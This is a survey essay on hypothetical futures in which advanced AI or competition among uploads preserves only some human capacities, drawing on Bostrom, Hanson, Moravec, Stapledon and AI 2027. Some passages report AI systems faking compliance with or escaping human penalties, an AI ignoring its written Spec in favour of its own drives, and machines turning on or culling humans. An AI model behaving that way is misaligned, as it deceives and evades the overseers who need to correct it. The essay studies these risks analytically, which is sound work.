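# Scenarios in which advanced AI keeps only some human capacities

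## What the scenarios describe and how they differ

Selective retention is a hypothetical outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which some human capacities survive and others disappear. For instance, a civilisation of machines might keep human skill with language but lose the human habits of joking and falling in love. A philosopher, a roboticist, an economist and a few novelists have imagined versions of this in thought experiments or stories, decades apart and without a common name for it.

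Selective retention lies between extinction that leaves nothing behind, in which no human capacity survives, and humans continuing as they are, in which all of them do. It covers a wide range of cases. Every biological human could die and the outcome would still count, as long as some human capacity kept working in another form. A world where people had lost only a trivial ability, such as wiggling their ears, would also fit the definition, though nobody would worry about it.

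Whether a capacity survives, in the sense used here, also depends on its origin. Whatever has the capacity must have got it from human beings, whether by descent, by copying or by the piece-by-piece conversion of a human mind. A pocket calculator can add, but it does not preserve anyone's ability to add, because engineers built it from scratch. Without this condition, any AI that could do arithmetic would count as a partial survival of humanity, and humanity could never count as having died out in a world with such AIs.

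### Basic concepts

A capacity is something that a mind or body can do or undergo. The term includes skills, such as calculating, but also feeling pain, getting bored and loving someone.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, uses a slightly stricter definition that covers every cognitive task, but the difference does not affect the scenarios. Once such systems exist, human thinking is no longer the only kind that can run an economy or a laboratory, and it becomes uncertain whether any particular human ability will survive.

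An emulation, or upload, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes how one might be made. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then use the images to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the connections between them, including how strong each connection is. If a large enough computer ran this map combined with computational models of how neurons work, the brain should go on working there.

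The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, imagines a society of such copies, which he calls ems. Talking to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compared emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the software, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the software runs even if no one knows how it works. The technology to emulate a brain does not exist. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson listed the missing pieces as cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell. He thought all three would probably be good enough within about a century.

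A module is a part of a mind that does one job and that someone could in principle copy, sell or replace separately. Bostrom gives the example of an upload that stops doing its own arithmetic and buys time on a specialist arithmetic module instead. Someone could emulate a whole brain by copying it, without a theory of what its larger parts do, but would need such a theory to extract the part that does arithmetic and connect it to parts of other people's minds. Human minds may not divide into separate modules, in which case several of the scenarios could not happen as described.

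A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Bostrom gives corporations and states as examples of things that most people value only as far as they serve human needs, and will close down without compunction when they no longer do. He contrasts these with things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, dancing, friendship and sport. Much of the worry about selective retention arises because a capacity can have great final value for its owner and no instrumental value for anyone else.

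### Early versions in fiction

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) includes a mock treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which developed from an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Its imaginary author fears that machines will evolve past people, who will live on as their attendants. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is closer to the modern scenarios. In it, a future human species makes biological "Great Brains" for the sake of pure intellect. The makers start with a human ovum, suppress the growth of the body and lower brain, and stimulate the cerebral hemispheres. Pumps and a chemical factory keep the tissue alive. The successful version, housed in a concrete turret about forty feet across, has boundless curiosity and a drive to construct things, but no instinctive fear, anger or tenderness, and no sexual feeling.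 In an earlier attempt, the makers also tried to remove pain but failed. After thousands of years, the Great Brains run out of discoveries. They conclude that their worst defect is a limited "insight into values", caused by having too little body and lower brain.

### What does the selecting

Two questions separate the scenarios: what selects the capacities that survive, and where those capacities then live.

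In one group of scenarios, competition rather than anyone's choice determines which human abilities survive, much as competition selects in a market or an ecosystem. Some abilities use resources without helping a mind compete. Minds that keep them lose ground to minds that don't, and the abilities eventually disappear. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) predicts that human minds in software would lose whatever did not help them compete, and Bostrom takes the possibility of a similar outcome seriously. Hanson also starts from competition but describes a quite different outcome. He assumes, as he told Fitch, that emulations are hard to modify, so the competitors in his scenario are whole human minds that still get angry and fall in love. Which abilities survive therefore depends on how precisely they can be separated from the rest of a mind, as well as on what selects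 among minds.

A single AI with no serious rival is under no such pressure, so it can keep human capacities that have no commercial value. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, engineered human-like creatures sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything they see, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives (tendencies that training has left in it and that it pursues for their own sake). What such an AI keeps depends on accidents of training, which makes it much harder to predict than what competition would leave.

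Human designers may also do the selecting. Stapledon's experimenters build the successor and shape its faculties directly. In the more recent version, people write down what an AI should protect or promote, and the AI acts on what they wrote. The fictional company in *AI 2027* has such a document, the "Spec", which contains goals, rules and principles for its models. In the story the AI never properly absorbs the Spec, so what remains depends on the AI's own drives. But if an AI did follow its instructions exactly, and the people who wrote them had remembered health and knowledge but forgotten friendship, friendship might disappear even though nobody opposed it.

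What anyone could do about the outcome depends on the scenario. One scrupulous firm, or one upload that keeps its sense of humour, can do little about competition because everyone else goes on competing. With a single dominant AI, the priority is to get its training right. If the problem is a faulty list, the remedy is a better list or some way to correct it later.

The selector can also change within a scenario. In Stapledon's story, human designers who want a great intellect choose the faculties of the Great Brains. The designers do not foresee that the Great Brains will later select among humans. The Brains breed a docile variety of human, whose will they control from a distance, and destroy the rest of the species except for a few specimens in cages.

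### Where the surviving capacities live

The most literal kind of survival is in altered bodies, as with the Great Brains and the office creatures of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* compares these creatures to corgis and humans to wolves. *Mitochondrial Singularity*, by the writer Joan Slonczewski (2013), roughly fits this group too. It suggests that people are becoming to their machines what mitochondria, once independent organisms, are to the cells they now supply with energy. On this view, a capacity that people lose may continue outside them, as when they stop remembering things because a device does it for them.

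Bostrom and Hanson both describe survivors that exist as software. Bostrom's are separate modules or vast colonies of modules, while Hanson's are complete emulated people, or ems. Because software is easy to copy, selection can act on individuals as well as on capacities. Hanson imagines training one em for a job and then making a million copies of it. Nearly every human capacity might survive this process, but only in the versions that belonged to a few very employable people, so everyone else's particular way of being funny or stubborn would be lost.

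A capacity might also survive inside the AI's mind. Moravec ends his essay with "superminds" that are no longer human in any sense but occasionally recall a human being from the distant past. With enough effort, he supposes, the recall becomes a simulation so detailed that the remembered person is as alive in it as anywhere. The recall might be accurate or "artistically enhanced", depending on the supermind's purposes, so the simulated person may not be complete.

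Stored records are the hardest to classify. In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead for future study or revival, and the scans go into a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants. A capacity is something a mind or body can do or undergo, so a stored scan has none. Until someone runs the scans, the outcome is extinction. Running them may bring back whole people, which is more than survives in most of the other scenarios.

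The table places the main scenarios by selector and location. Some works appear twice because they describe more than one kind of remnant.

| Scenario | What selects | What survives | What disappears | Where the surviving part lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Brains (Stapledon) | Human designers | Curiosity, constructiveness, manual skill | Instinctive fear, anger, tenderness, sexual feeling | Living brain tissue on mechanical life support |
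| Streamlined minds (Moravec) | Competition for computing space and time | Thinking that earns its keep | The simulated body, the interpretation of sense data, in the end the human thought processes too | Software minds that resemble AIs |
| Recalled people (Moravec) | The purposes of superminds | As much of a past person as the recall reproduces | Whatever the recall leaves out or alters | The AI's own mind |
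| Outsourced minds (Bostrom) | Competition among uploads | Functions that other minds will pay for | Functions that are cheaper to buy in; perhaps consciousness | Loose modules and colonies of modules |
| All work and no play (Bostrom) | Competition | Productive labour, possibly conscious | Humour, love, art, games | Uploads or other artificial workers |
| Society of ems (Hanson) | Competition among whole emulations | Most of human psychology, from a few productive people | The biological body; the minds that nobody copies | Emulations |
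| Office creatures (*AI 2027*) | One AI's drives | Human-like watching and approving | The rest of human life | Engineered bodies |
| Memory bank (*AI 2027*) | The same AI | Information about brains and genomes | All activity and experience, unless someone runs the scans | A stored record |
| Absorption (Slonczewski) | Usefulness to the larger system | An open question | Functions that machines take over | Humans inside a system of machines |
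| Incomplete list of values | Human designers, through a document | What the list names | What its writers forgot | Any of these, depending on what the AI builds |

### How likely the authors think them

Few of these authors attach a probability to what they describe. Butler and Stapledon were writing novels, and Slonczewski poses a question. Bostrom writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would run this way by default. He wants to weaken confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes. Moravec writes much of his essay in the future tense, as if reporting, but does not say how likely it is that human minds will be stripped down.

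*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It presents its scenario as a best guess but also as one of many possible futures, with uncertainty that grows substantially beyond 2026. The office creatures appear in the 2030s, and *AI 2027* compares predicting the years of events before them to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player.

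Hanson offers a rare numerical estimate. According to Fitch, *The Age of Em* puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Those odds are for every part of a very detailed description coming true, which would be unlikely for any description that long. The chance that emulations of some kind will one day do most of the work could be far higher. Hanson fixes a set of assumptions and asks what standard social science implies about the world they define, so his conclusions depend on those assumptions. Bostrom's argument is also conditional, since one can accept everything he says about a market in mental modules and still doubt that anyone will ever extract a module from a brain.

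## The view that competition would strip minds down to what pays

Moravec and Bostrom both start from software minds that have to pay for the computers they run on. Every part of such a mind adds to its running costs, so a capacity such as humour or friendship could disappear just because it earned nothing, even if no one disliked it.

### Moravec's market in computing space

Moravec imagines a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Uploaded humans live in it alongside AI programs that are at least as clever as people at mathematics, engineering, business or art. Everyone sells their work for the memory and computing time they need to live. Some turn untouched matter into more computer, some write programs that can become part of a customer's mind, and some work as agents on commission. Those that earn less than they use shrink and vanish, or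 merge with others, as companies do now.

Moravec thinks a human mind needs at least the illusion of having a body, so an upload competing in this market would have to run a simulated body and surroundings. He points to sensory deprivation tanks, where people floating in darkness and silence start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He guesses that a brain takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a brain with its body and immediate surroundings about 10¹⁸. On those figures, some 99.9% of an upload's storage would hold its body and surroundings rather than its mind. A chess program, his example of a mind with no body, doesn't simulate wooden pieces or an opponent's stare, but works directly on a compact mathematical description of the game.

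The body also slows the upload down. An upload can only deal with data presented as something it can see, so the system has to show other programs as animals or demons and accounting entries as coins. The upload's mind then has to turn the coins back into numbers. Moravec compares the upload to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins.

The upload first loses its simulated body and the parts of its mind that interpret sense data. A simpler program replaces both and produces roughly the same effect in consciousness. The upload still sees faces and colours, but the program leaves out any detail that the upload would not have noticed. The upload now needs less computing power, but it is still slower than AIs that process the same data with methods designed for the task. It therefore buys programs from the AIs to replace more and more of its innermost mental processes, until no trace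 of a body remains in the way it thinks. Moravec expects the result to have wonderful clarity and breadth, but says it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Moravec's figures support the early part of this argument much better than the end. A thousandfold saving on storage is a very good reason to drop the simulated body, and an upload that did so might hardly notice. But he doesn't estimate the savings from replacing the innermost processes, the step at which the human being would disappear. He also assumes that someone could replace those processes one at a time. And he allows that a few uploads might earn a living from "human-flavored art", so even in his market some could get paid for staying as they are.

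### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has in the past. His first reply is that past success may have been luck. If life had died out on 99.9% of planets before observers evolved, the few observers who did evolve would still look back on an unbroken record of success. His second reply is that even a reliable trend can stop, and he describes two ways this one might.

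In "The Mindless Outsourcers", neuroscientists learn to isolate modules from uploaded minds and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and standards spread. Competitive uploads then outsource arithmetic, then the skill of putting thoughts into words, and finally the running of their own lives, which they leave to modules that scan their goals and manage their assets. Uploads that keep these functions may enjoy doing so, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

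Bostrom fears that the modules and colonies of modules might not be conscious, which would leave an enormously rich economy with nobody to enjoy it. He does not mind that the survivors are machines, since a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much to him as one made of neurons. He compares colonies of modules to corporations, which most people do not think have feelings of their own. But a brain is also a colony of parts, and it does have feelings. The argument does not settle which of the two a colony of modules would resemble, so the loss of consciousness is only a possibility.

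Bostrom himself raises the objection that a mathematics module may work well only with a language module that fits it, and that both may need a matching executive module. Human-sized bundles of abilities would then be the most efficient units, and outsourcing would hardly work. He replies that he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy one of their parts or send large amounts of data straight into another brain. Without those limits, the best design could be quite different. This argument gives optimists reason to be less confident, but predicting that minds will split into separate modules would require evidence that human abilities can be separated.

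The other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", could happen even if human abilities cannot be separated. The workers are conscious, possibly complete human minds, but those who spend time on love, games or parenting lose out to those who only work. Bostrom imagines the winners doing drab, repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario needs much less new technology than the outsourcing one. People already differ in how much leisure they want, so if someone could copy the most driven people cheaply, selection could act on that difference straight away.

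### Why people have time for fun at all

Bostrom gives two reasons not to assume that dancing and joking must give a competitive advantage just because evolution produced creatures that do both.

Bostrom first argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, because their inherited tastes do not fit the conditions they now live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but little interest in reproductive success itself. If technology and society stayed fixed long enough, selection would probably correct this. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman.

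Biological humans reproduce slowly, since a baby takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is already an adult. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, much faster than any economy could grow. Average income would fall until most minds could barely pay for their computing, as Thomas Malthus expected for the working class of his day. A guaranteed income would not help, because a state that offered one and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Even expanding into space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources more slowly than exponential copying would use them. The leisure people now have may therefore depend on a temporary gap between how fast the economy grows and how fast people reproduce.

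The disequilibrium does not explain dancing itself, as people in the Pleistocene danced too. Here Bostrom turns to costly signals, which are displays that an animal cannot easily fake. Only a fit peacock can afford an extravagant tail, so the tail tells peahens something true. Humour and music may similarly show off a healthy mind. If so, minds in the future might need to show off as well, and some of the things people enjoy could survive for that reason. He has three replies:

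- Many of the flamboyant displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves do not need mates.
- Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove what they are like. Lenders today trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly.
- Some costly signals are worthless or harmful. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Signalling could survive in a form like that while music died out.

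The second reply is the strongest because it explains what would replace the display. It is weaker for emulations, because an auditor might not be able to learn much by inspecting a copied brain. But the auditor could still run the copy through a series of tests, which would probably take fewer resources than a lifetime of writing poetry.

### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with more attention to the people living in such a world. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, biological humans might be very poor and live off savings or state subsidies. Employers might select digital workers who liked their work so much that it would hardly matter whether they were legally slaves. Copies would be cheap to make, so employers might switch many of them off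 after a short time.

According to the book, competition could also select for or against happiness, depending on whether workers produce more when they are cheerful or when they have a sullen fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom does not claim to know which. He suggests that play in particular might disappear, because young animals play mainly to learn skills and a mind that starts life with an adult's skills has less need to.

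Grace did not think biological humans were especially likely to become poor. She thought they would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too fast. In the comments, Hanson objected to the comparison with slavery, arguing that emulations might work long hours for low pay but would feel no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to, and could live in surroundings that people today would call luxurious. Another reader answered that the luxury would last only as long as it did not distract anyone from work. Both could be right, since competition puts pressure on pleasures that reduce output but not on a splendid view from the office window. The pressure against raising a child would be much stronger because it takes years.

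### How slower growers lose ground

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. He says fitness-maximizers, which use all their resources for growth and copying, could outcompete them in two senses. The fitness-maximizers might take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until none of those agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep everything they own, and even grow in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers would use up matter and energy that could have supported lives worth living.

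A simple calculation shows how fast the eudaemonic agents' share of resources could shrink. Suppose they start with 99 of 100 units and their holdings grow by 9% each period, while fitness-maximizers start with 1 unit and grow theirs by 10%. After *n* periods the eudaemonic agents have 99 × 1.09ⁿ units and the fitness-maximizers have 1.10ⁿ. The eudaemonic share falls slowly at first and is still above 97% after 100 periods. The two groups have equal amounts at around period 503, and the eudaemonic share falls below 1% after about 1,007 periods.

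That takes a millennium if a period is a year, and less than three years if it is a day. Growth of 10% a day means doubling in about a week, which is slow by the standard Bostrom suggests for uploads. The size of the original minority makes little difference, since the process would take only about twice as long if the fitness-maximizers began with a millionth of the resources. During the process, average growth rises from just over 9% to nearly 10%. This is a small case of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that "mean fitness increases monotonically in the absence of mutation".

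The calculation assumes that nobody pays taxes, nobody steals and resources never run out. Less obviously, it also assumes that the two growth rates never change.

Suppose the eudaemonic agents can invest as profitably as anyone else, and grow at 9% rather than 10% only because they spend a tenth of their gains on enjoyment. This gap in growth lasts only if they keep spending a tenth as they get richer. If they spend the same fixed amount every period as they did in the first, that amount soon becomes trivial next to their wealth, and their share settles at about 98.9%. But if they use their wealth to make more eudaemonic agents, each of whom also wants to enjoy life, the spending grows with the population and their share declines as before. The outcome therefore depends heavily on Grace's condition that they not multiply too fast.

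Limited resources would stop this growth long before period 1,007, when the eudaemonic agents would otherwise own about 5 × 10³⁷ times as much as they started with. By Moravec's estimates, the solar system has room for about 10³⁶ uploads with their bodies and surroundings. If one unit supports one upload, a population that began with 100 uploads would fill that space at around period 870, with the eudaemonic share at about 3.4%. After that, neither group could grow except by taking from the other. If property were secure, the eudaemonic agents would stay at 3.4%, which is still an enormous number of people. If it were not, they could disappear altogether, which is the first of Bostrom's senses of losing.

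Much then depends on whether property would be secure. A 2016 post on Hanson's scenario at Econlib, an economics website, argues that it might well be. According to the post, people who own most of the wealth are hardly marginal just because others outnumber them and do the work. Biological humans would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and the post argues that Hanson makes little effort to show otherwise.

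A second post at Econlib (2016) gives a good reason to doubt that this would last. Emulations could live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up to a large one over a human lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that they run a thousand times faster than people and that each of their generations has a 0.1% chance of turning on the humans. The chance of this happening within one human generation is about 63%. The emulations would also have time to grow distant from people who were rich, few and no longer useful to them.

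Theft would also make the eudaemonic share shrink much faster. If the fitness-maximizers take 1% of the eudaemonic agents' holdings every period, that share falls below 1% after 273 periods instead of 1,007. The result is the same without theft if 1% of the eudaemonic agents, by wealth, turn into fitness-maximizers each period. Bostrom worries about this conversion as well, since values may drift over very long lives or fail to pass to the next generation.

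He does not think open war would necessarily eliminate the eudaemonic agents. Unlike plants competing for light, they could form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an ally and prove it. Some eudaemonic agents might then be on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. He regards war as a destructive and risky way to reach peace.

### Taxes, subsidies and a singleton

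Bostrom sees problems with trying to prevent fitness-maximizers from arising. He thinks advanced minds could eliminate copying errors almost entirely. The bigger problem is that a mind can change its character by growing up, learning something or installing a new ability, and a society that banned every risky change would stagnate. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear.

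Bostrom prefers changing incentives to banning outsourcing, which would be crude because many tasks are, by assumption, best outsourced. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people outsourced only where it brought the greatest returns. In the example above, a tax of one tenth of the fitness-maximizers' gains would cut their growth to 9% and hold the shares at 99 to 1, however the revenue was used. If the government paid the revenue to the eudaemonic agents, a tax of only 5% would let their share fall to half and then hold it there. These policies don't require getting rid of the fitness-maximizers. Bostrom notes that even robots with no feelings could be good neighbours if they increased the total resources available.

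People who want eudaemonic minds to survive could pay for them without any tax. Apart from theft and changing values, the main problem is that the minds' survival is a public good. A million people may all want minds that joke and dance to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make no difference and spends the money on something else.

A tax also requires someone to find out who owes it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study a related problem in a mathematical model of AI systems that reproduce. In one part of the model, humans penalise systems that fail to serve them, reducing how much those systems can copy themselves. Systems can comply, ignore the rule, fake compliance or escape. Suppose compliance reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escape by 20%, and inspectors are wrong a tenth of the time. Honest systems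 then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore the rule grow fastest. Above it, systems that fake compliance do, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never punish successful fakes. A government taxing outsourced minds could face the same difficulty, particularly if it could not look inside them.

The good behaviour might not outlast the penalty. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping humans reduces an AI's growth by 5%, and AIs go through 50 generations for every human generation. Once humans lose control and give helpful systems no other advantage, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its former level within one human generation.

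Bostrom's deeper worry is that competition between countries would undermine the tax. A country that protects leisure and conscious minds will produce less than a neighbour that does not, and in the long run the neighbour will win. Selection then continues among countries instead of individuals. Governments that foresee this may weaken these protections before any rival has overtaken them. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy, because it has no outside competitors.

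His examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine and even a shared moral code that enforces itself, so it would not have to be a dictatorship. It could leave most people alone most of the time. Members of Grace's reading group tried to find a looser arrangement. One suggested giving votes and a basic income to each family of copies instead of each individual, so that nobody could gain power just by copying. Another replied that someone would still have to stop the families from robbing one another, and that a power strong enough to do this everywhere would be a singleton.

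A singleton might have the wrong aims. Bostrom acknowledges that it could make an oppressive regime both global and permanent, and he treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a separate question. The lack of rivals that makes a singleton useful also makes its mistakes hard to correct. It could protect music without being outcompeted, but it could just as easily abolish music, and no other country would be left to show people what they were missing. To subsidise eudaemonic minds, it would also need an official definition of one. A mistake in that definition could do as much harm as competition would have done, and there might be nobody able to correct it.

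### Selection among AI systems today

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay that extends Bostrom's argument, Kaj Sotala describes a 1967 laboratory experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The strands that copied fastest took over, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala fears that human nature will be stripped down in a similar way as technology removes the limits that make it useful, and he doubts that a singleton would prevent this.

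However, Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, so it only had to copy itself. Minds in Moravec's market have to produce something that others will buy, and would keep whatever abilities that takes. The experiment shows that selection can remove parts quickly once they are useless, but not which parts of a human mind would be useless in an economy.

For any of this to happen among AI systems, they must vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment that met these conditions in a very simple form. Language models competed in a simulated market, and only their system prompts, the standing instructions each model receives, differed between them or passed from parent to offspring. Although the agents could not scheme or plan against one another, they developed undesirable traits that the market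 did not directly reward.

The explanation was that some traits change together because they share a mechanism. Here, accuracy at mathematical reasoning was linked to the amount of text a model used. This complicates the argument that competition would strip away whatever doesn't pay, because competition can spread a useless trait that is linked to a useful one. A human capacity with no economic value might therefore survive because it shares a mechanism with a valuable one.

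Some researchers think the comparison with natural selection is misleading. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals became selfish and domineering because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. An AI could therefore reason like a human without wanting power as humans do. This is a fair answer to the fear that AI systems will try to enslave or exterminate humanity. It is a much weaker answer to Bostrom, because his tireless workers do not need to be selfish, and a market that selected purely for usefulness could produce them.

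Selection for usefulness might preserve some of the worst human traits the longest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression and deception in humans, and that training AI systems in competitive settings with many agents could favour them again.

It is unsettled how strong the selection would be. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* mentions a continuing debate over how far evolution happens in AI systems. The theory of self-designing AIs, in which each generation of AIs designs the next, leaves out communication between AIs and does not let them adapt their designs to other AIs or to humans. No experiment can test selection on uploads, since no uploads exist.

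Lo and Zhao show that the fastest grower in normal times need not win in the end. AI systems of the same family share software and hardware, so one failure can hit all of them together. Being helpful slows a family's growth a little in most periods, but it saves the family in a bad one if humans rescue the systems that have been helpful. Shared failures could also let the slower growers in the earlier calculation keep up. If a failure every hundred periods destroyed 60% of the fitness-maximizers' holdings and spared everyone else's, it would cancel their entire advantage.

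This protection depends on humans being able to tell which systems have helped, and on the systems continuing to need rescue. Lo and Zhao simulated AIs that could partly repair themselves. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the sequence of failures. In 52% of runs, the AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations for human growth to continue. In one of the other runs, too few failures came early on, the AI population grew too fast, and the human population fell towards zero.

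## The view that human abilities come only as a whole

Moravec's and Bostrom's stripped-down minds depend on someone being able to take a human mind apart. Hanson thinks people will learn to copy brains long before they learn to do that. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy as competitive as Bostrom's, but where competition selects mainly among whole people. Employers choose whom to copy and can change very little about the people they copy.

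Hanson assumes that brains, like the old software he compares them to, will still be poorly understood when the first ems appear, so nobody will be able to reorganise an em usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He concludes that ems are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely.

### Whom the economy would copy

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of running an em once technicians have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. He calls the copies of one original a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, and the scans would destroy their brains. Later scans would be of young people, who learn better.

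Robin Hanson expects ems, or emulated human brains, to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and seldom neurotic, because such people are more productive. For the same reason, they would tend to be married, religious and early risers. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more. They would be workaholics who might work 12 hours a day, but they would still be recognisably human.

Critics doubt that the people chosen for emulation would be so well rounded. One Econlib post predicts that employers would pick "robot-like humans" to emulate, which would make talk of ems' love lives silly. Another Econlib post (2016) points out that humans would at first control which brains they copied, and could select for docility or enslave the ems. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit in owning ems.

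The critics rightly point out that an employer who cannot remove someone's interest in friendship can still select a person who never had much. Hanson's portrait relies on what productive people are like on average, but an employer who picks a thousand people out of eight billion is picking one in eight million. Married people may be better workers on average, but the best worker for a given job might still be unmarried and not even particularly sociable.

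### What employers could adjust

Hanson does allow some editing. Ems might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, and they might come to care less about art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest, such as those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks a few crude tweaks would be enough to produce the outcome Bostrom fears. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he quotes Hanson's suggestion that ems might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with an on-off switch, and replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this. Stimulants already sharpen attention. In an em they would have no bodily side effects and could act on one brain region at a time, and an employer could restore any worker who went wrong using a backup. An employer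 might also control the brain's reward centre directly. Workers could then be unable to think about anything but their task, and have no desire to. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between that world and an economy with no people in it.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the supposed distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities outside the immediate task. Workers who attend only to the task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and follow office politics, and love and sex can help with relationships. These habits all arose because they once helped people compete, so he thinks it would make more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start from scratch. He limits this argument to the early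 em era and offers no assurances about the long term.

This is a good reply when the worker is a manager or an inventor. It is much weaker for what Hanson calls spurs, copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, often on tasks that take a subjective hour. A copy that exists for only an hour has little need for the abilities used in office politics, and even less for those used in a marriage.

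The incentive to find better tweaks would also be enormous. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply imagined a modified em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. Its copies could take over an entire industry, and the researchers who licensed the change would collect 5% of that industry's wages until someone found a better one.

Small changes could add up, too. Suppose that each of Hanson's 1,000 tweaks reduced an em's interest in friendship by 0.1%, and that the effects multiplied. An em with all of them would keep about 37% of its original interest, and one with 5,000 such tweaks would keep less than 1%. No one would have removed the em's capacity for friendship, but it would hardly ever use it. The calculation fails if tweaks interfere with one another, as they might in a brain as complicated as Hanson supposes.

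Nobody knows how much editing a brain would tolerate. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor lists Hanson's claim that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the most uncertain assumptions in his book. Brains can also be resilient. Surgeons have removed or disconnected a whole hemisphere in some children with severe epilepsy, and many of those children went on to walk and talk. In an economy of brain emulations, an emulation of half a brain might even have an advantage, because it would cost less for the same amount of work if it needed half the hardware and did more than half the work of a whole one.

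### Whether efficient work would be enjoyable

Hanson does not regard the em world as a catastrophe. He says people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and ems do well on that test. They also do well on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. Ems would differ from people today about as much as people today differ from farmers and foragers, who would have disliked much about modern life. Hanson grants that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values, but he asks them to look at it first from the point of view of its inhabitants.

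An example from Slate Star Codex suggests that this point of view could mislead. An em spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in an excellent mood. Asked about their lives, the ems could sincerely describe constant holidays, even though 99.9% of them are working at any moment. Hanson expects ems to see the end of such a copy as forgetting a part of themselves rather than as a death.

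Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, is less willing to guess how the workers would feel. People around the world now rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he thinks it risky to extrapolate from this to ems. Owners could adjust an em's mood for profit with digital equivalents of drugs or surgery. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one was healthy and well regarded, in which case human brains could be more cheerful than efficient work requires.

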